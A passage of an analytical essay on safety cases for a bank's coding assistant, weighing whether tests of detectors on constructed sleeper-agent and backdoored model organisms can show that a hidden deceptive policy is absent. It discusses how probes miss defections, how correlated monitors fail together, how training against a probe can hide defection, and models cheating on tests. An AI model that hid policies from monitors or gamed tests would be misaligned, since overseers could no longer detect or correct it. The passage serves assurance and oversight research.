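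Organism research is open to a similar bias. To show that an organism is lying, its makers have to find out what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that they can therefore use only organisms whose lies someone can detect in at least one setting. They verified their organisms by reading the models' private reasoning. A judge that also reads the private reasoning was the only detector that stayed strong on these organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. They attribute part of the judge's success to how they verified the organisms.

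One remedy is to look for failures without relying on anyone to suspect them first. Wen and colleagues had correct answers for every question, so they could identify misleading answers that had fooled all the evaluators. The bank could similarly pay specialists to examine every line of a random sample of the assistant's code, whether or not the probe had raised an alarm. This would work for vulnerabilities, which an expert can recognise given enough time, but it would be expensive if they were rare. If the assistant defected on one prompt in 100,000, the specialists would have to examine 100,000 answers to expect to find a single case.

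Researchers can also record how each failure was found and report the detector's results separately for each route. Failures that passed an audit and surfaced months later are the most useful, because at least one method had already missed them. If the company kept the activations, it could run a probe on data from before the discovery to see whether the probe would have flagged the failure. The misbehaviour in Mythos 5 that Anthropic's audit did not anticipate would be a good candidate. A probe that caught most of the late discoveries would justify more confidence than one that caught the same number of obvious failures.

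When two groups search independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many failures both have missed. If users report 30 failures, auditors find 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 30 × 20 / 12, or 50. Together the groups have found 38, which leaves an estimated 12 that neither has found. But if both groups tend to find the blatant failures, their lists will overlap more than they would if the searches were independent, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also covers only failures that have already occurred, so it would leave out a policy in the bank's assistant that is triggered by next year's date.

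## When a defeater may be marked resolved

Even the best of these tests will leave the bank's reviewer with incomplete evidence, but she still has to enter a status for the defeater. She could defend any of three positions on how much evidence from model organisms should count.

### Three positions on organism evidence

The strictest position is that evidence from model organisms alone never resolves a defeater about unplanted failures, because a detector that works only on planted policies would also pass every test on organisms. Smith and colleagues take a similar view. They accept that detectors developed on simple cases may also work on real strategic deception, but object that nobody can currently test whether they do.

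This position applies only to failures that nobody planted. The reviewer might instead worry that an attacker planted a backdoor by putting poisoned examples in the assistant's training data. Makers of model organisms also plant backdoors, so organisms trained on poisoned data would be examples of the threat itself. Tests on enough of them could resolve that defeater for attackers who use similar methods.

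Another position is that the evidence required should scale with the harm at stake and with how much the safety case depends on the countermeasure. Safety engineers already work this way. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of software for commercial aircraft, which has five levels of assurance, from A to E. Measuring risk as likelihood times consequence shows why. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an assistant has a hidden policy and a 30% chance that its monitor would miss it (both figures are invented). If the worst outcome is an offensive staff newsletter that costs the bank £10,000, the expected loss is £30. If it is a back door that costs £100 million, the expected loss is £300,000. The safety case also depends less on the monitor if two engineers read every line of the assistant's code.

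However, Bloomfield and Rushby relax only the amount of evidence and rigour they require for less risky systems. They still insist that the argument be logically sound. By the same rule, the developer of a newsletter assistant could offer weaker evidence for the representativeness claim but could not leave the claim out.

A developer may argue that no single countermeasure will ever be good enough and ask for joint credit for several imperfect ones, but the credit they deserve depends on how often they fail together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises the possibility that several diverse arguments would help, since high confidence in the individual parts of a case is very hard to reach. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten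 fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the ten always fail in the same cases, the chance that all of them fail is still 10%. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many failure modes.

The strict position seems right about the word "resolved". Scaling the evidence to the harm is sensible when the reviewer decides how much support each step needs and which doubts the bank can accept. Pieces of evidence can receive joint credit only if they are independent, which the developer would have to show.

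### Two detectors tested on the same organisms

Suppose the developer adds a second detector that also reads the assistant's activations. On the sleeper agents, the probe misses 5% of defections and the new detector misses 10%, and the two show no tendency to miss the same ones. The developer multiplies the two rates and claims that the pair would miss 0.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby work through a case with the same numbers, in which software testing leaves a 5% doubt about a claim and automatic analysis of the code leaves a 10% doubt. If the two methods are independent, the combined doubt is 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply by their confidence that the methods are diverse and independent enough. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, lower than the 95% from testing alone. The calculation is harsh because it gives no credit if independence fails. If they instead assume that one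 method's coverage lies entirely within the other's, confidence stays at the stronger method's 95%.

For the bank, the reviewer can estimate the overlap more directly. She thinks there is an even chance that a hidden policy in the assistant would be as prominent as in the sleeper agents. If it were fainter, she would expect each activation detector to miss 80% of defections. She also considers a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities in the finished code. It misses 30% of them, however the model represents its intentions. (These figures are invented too.)

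| Defections missed by | Prominent signal | Faint signal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5% | 80% | 42.5% |
| Second activation detector | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Both activation detectors | 0.5% | 64% | 32% |
| Code scanner | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Both probe and code scanner | 1.5% | 24% | 13% |

The organism tests cover only cases where the signal is prominent. In those cases, adding the second activation detector cuts misses tenfold. Overall, it cuts them only from 42.5% to about 32%, because both detectors depend on the same signal. On the organisms, the scanner misses three times as many defections as the second detector, yet it is a much better addition to the probe. Dung and Mai make the same point about research priorities, arguing that a less reliable technique often deserves priority if it fails in different cases.

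The developer cannot discover this problem by checking whether his two detectors miss the same prompts on the organisms, because in the example those misses are independent. The misses become linked only in a model with a fainter signal, where both detectors get worse together, and he has not tested such a model.

The scanner also has to examine all the code. If the bank runs it only on answers the probe has flagged, both have to detect a defection, and about 60% of defections are missed.

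A second piece of favourable evidence can lower confidence. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled confidence in the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. They combined 10,006 tests without a failure with a formal check that the system met its specification. In one of their examples, confidence in the claim began at 80%. The formal check alone raised it to 96.6%, and the tests alone raised it to 99.96%, but the two together raised it to only 96.7%.

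This happened because, in the example, a system was more likely to pass the formal check if its specification was wrong. Passing therefore raised the doubt about the specification from about 0.03% to nearly 4%. If the specification was wrong, the standard for judging the tests was probably wrong too, so the clean test record was weaker evidence. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the numbers in this example may be unrealistic. In a more plausible example, a second line of argument cut the doubt to a third of its previous level. Still, they call independence "extremely elusive" in systems with duplicate components and suspect the same is true of arguments.

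Something similar could happen with the sleeper agents. Even some random directions did well on one of them, so the reviewer already has reason to suspect that the agents' defections are easy to detect. Each new detector that succeeds on the same organisms gives her a little more reason to suspect this.

### A status record for defeaters

The record proposed here combines these ideas with ideas from the assurance literature, and no standards body has adopted it. The record has four statuses.

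| Status | What someone has shown | How the safety case may use the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nothing yet that answers the doubt | It may not rely on it |
| Answered on constructed organisms only | The countermeasure works on named organisms | As an extra safeguard on which no claim depends |
| Resolved within a stated scope | The doubt does not hold for the current system in the stated use | As support for a claim within that scope |
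| Accepted as residual risk | The doubt remains, but its likelihood and harm are tolerable | Only for the reduction in risk that the evidence supports |

A defeater does not have to pass through all four. A risk owner might accept a small doubt that nobody has investigated with organisms, and a developer might resolve another by removing the feature that caused it. The status "answered on constructed organisms only" lets a reviewer give credit for a real result without treating the doubt as gone. While a defeater has that status, the claim it attacks remains unsupported.

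In the software for Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and colleagues treat an accepted residual risk as a false defeater, so the claims above it can be marked true, just as they would if someone had refuted the doubt. A manager who reads only the top claim cannot tell whether a doubt was refuted or accepted, so the bank should list its accepted risks beside that claim.

Before entering "resolved", the reviewer should check seven conditions:

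1. The entry states the doubt precisely enough for someone to show that it is false. "The model may be deceptive" is too vague.
2. The developer has written down the representativeness claim and supported it with evidence other than the detector's success on organisms.
3. The countermeasure could have failed the test. The developer finalised it beforehand, and a crude method failed where it succeeded.
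4. It works on organisms made by several unrelated recipes, preferably including some that outsiders designed to defeat it.
5. It has caught unplanted failures of a relevant kind, or the entry explains why no such evidence exists and what supports the representativeness claim instead.
6. The entry gives the alarm threshold, the error rates at that threshold, and who will do what when an alarm sounds.
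7. Someone independent of the developer has reviewed all of this.

The condition about unplanted failures could become a loophole, because an explanation for missing evidence is not evidence. It should never be enough to explain that nobody has looked. If the defeater concerns poisoned data, the developer can reasonably explain the missing evidence by saying that planted backdoors are the threat. If it concerns a policy that arose by accident, the developer needs strong evidence of another kind, such as evidence of how the model uses the probe's direction, or has to narrow the scope.

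In their earlier report on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that assessors end the independent review with a "sentencing statement". In it, assessors explain their judgement, confirm that they have actively explored doubts, and identify what evidence could prove the case wrong. They may also conclude that the case is insufficient for a judgement.

### What reopens an entry

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid) lists three things that can challenge a safety case during a system's life: new regulations, new evidence and changes to the design. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) adds that a change in how or where people use a system can invalidate old evidence in ways that may not be obvious. When the reviewer approves an entry, she should therefore list the events that would reopen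 it, while everyone still remembers what the argument depends on.

| Event | Why the old evidence may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the architecture or base model | The probe's direction may have a different meaning in the new model |
| Further training affects the signal that the probe reads | The assistant may learn to misbehave without raising its score |
| Someone finds a real failure that the probe missed | The claim that the monitor catches such failures is false as it stands |
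| A new organism within the stated scope evades the probe | The scope includes a case that the countermeasure cannot handle |
| The bank gives the assistant new tools, users or system prompts | Different cues could trigger a hidden policy, and the false-alarm rate may change |
| The bank raises the threshold or cuts the team that handles alarms | The tested arrangement is no longer the one in use |

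Training is easy to overlook as a reason to reopen a defeater because it may look like an improvement. If the developer rewards the assistant for keeping the probe's score low, later low scores could mean that the assistant has stopped defecting or that it now represents defection differently. The probe can no longer distinguish these cases, so the defeater should not stay marked resolved on the basis of the probe's earlier results.

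According to *Safety Case Maintenance*, a literature review, companies still review changes by hand, which is expensive and prone to error, and the published methods flag more of a safety case than a change affects. If every minor update reopened every entry for weeks, the bank's staff would probably start ignoring the record. An entry should return to "open" immediately if the probe misses a real failure or if a model is trained on the probe's score. After a small change to a system prompt, the bank could rerun a fixed set of tests within a few days and keep the entry marked resolved if the results hold.

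### The completed record for the linear probe

The bank's reviewer can now fill in the entry for the sleeper-agent doubt.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The assistant may have a hidden behaviour that survived safety training and whose cue was absent from the tests. It could then put a vulnerability into the payment system without anyone noticing. |
| What it attacks | The inference from clean tests to clean code in deployment |
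| Countermeasure | A linear probe that scores each prompt before the assistant answers |
| Representativeness claim | A hidden policy in this assistant would show up along the probe's direction about as strongly as in the sleeper agents. The developer has offered no separate evidence for this. |
| Could the probe have failed? | Yes, and it showed no separation on the base model. But some random directions also did well on the sleeper agent. |
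| Other recipes | It worked on the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tested. On the organisms of Mahmoud and colleagues, average AUROC per model was 40% to 67%. |
| Unplanted failures | An adapted version did little better than chance in the one test, by Wen and colleagues. That model may not have known that its answers were wrong. |
| Threshold and response | Not stated for this assistant |
| Independent review | The bank's reviewer has read the published results. No outside group has tested the probe on this assistant. |
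| Status | Answered on constructed organisms only, namely the sleeper agents that Anthropic tested |
| Reopening events | All those listed above, plus any published test of the probe on an unplanted hidden policy |

With this status, the safety case may say:

> Anthropic trained sleeper agents, and a linear probe separated the prompts that triggered their hidden behaviour from other prompts, with an AUROC of 99.3% on the main model. Similar probes did much worse on other researchers' backdoored models. Nobody has shown that the probe would detect a hidden policy in this assistant. We use it as an extra safeguard, and no claim in this safety case depends on it.

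The safety case may not include the claim "our monitor detects sleeper agents with 99.3% accuracy". The 99.3% figure is an AUROC, not the share of cases the monitor gets right, and a reader would naturally take "sleeper agents" to include any model with a hidden policy.

The developer might then ask the bank to accept the doubt as a residual risk. For payment code, the reviewer should refuse. In their report on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby say that a doubt cannot be residual if its own risk is above the threshold for concern. They also exclude doubts about whether the lower claims in an argument establish the claim above them, because such doubts could have serious consequences if true. Both exclusions seem to apply to the sleeper-agent doubt.

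The bank could still use the assistant if it changed the system, for example by stopping the assistant from altering payment code directly, running a scanner on everything it writes, and having an engineer examine every change before release. The claim that no vulnerability reaches the payment system would then depend on the scanner and the engineer, and the bank can test both with known vulnerabilities. A risk owner could accept the remaining doubt about what they miss if it were small enough. The probe could keep running, but the safety case would no longer depend on it.

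### Two objections

The developer may object that nobody can meet this standard, because researchers have no confirmed examples of models that scheme without being trained or told to. This is a fair objection for the broadest doubt, that a model might strategically deceive its developers. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time did not do this at all in natural settings. The agent incidents of 2026 do not settle the matter, because researchers have not yet worked out what caused them. Until someone can test a detector on confirmed cases, leaving the broad doubt unresolved accurately reflects the evidence.

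But the bank does not need a confirmed schemer for every doubt. A model that was not meant to cheat on programming tests but learned to do so would be a relevant test case for a coding assistant, even if it had no long-term plan. Smith and colleagues suggest that detecting specified behaviours in current models may be far easier than building a full detector of strategic deception.

The developer can also offer evidence about how he built the assistant. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases that argue only from tests at deployment, pointing out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because test flights end without a crash. Although they would not validate the probe, records of where the training data came from and what the training rewarded could be evidence against a hidden policy, which matters when a risk owner decides whether to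 accept a doubt.

A permanent residual entry could also give developers little reason to improve. If a risk owner signs the entry once and never reads it again, it would be an example of the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues warn of, in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. But marking the doubt "resolved" too early would give developers even less reason to keep working on it.

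The bank can give the developer reasons to improve. It can make each acceptance expire after six months, so that the risk owner has to sign again and explain what has changed. It can let the assistant write code for more important systems as the evidence gets better. It can also limit how many doubts it accepts. Bloomfield and Rushby treat a doubt as minor if it is tolerable alone but could be intolerable combined with others like it, and suggest that ten might be acceptable where a hundred would not. If the bank sets a limit of ten, a developer who has reached it must resolve an old doubt before asking the bank to accept a new one.
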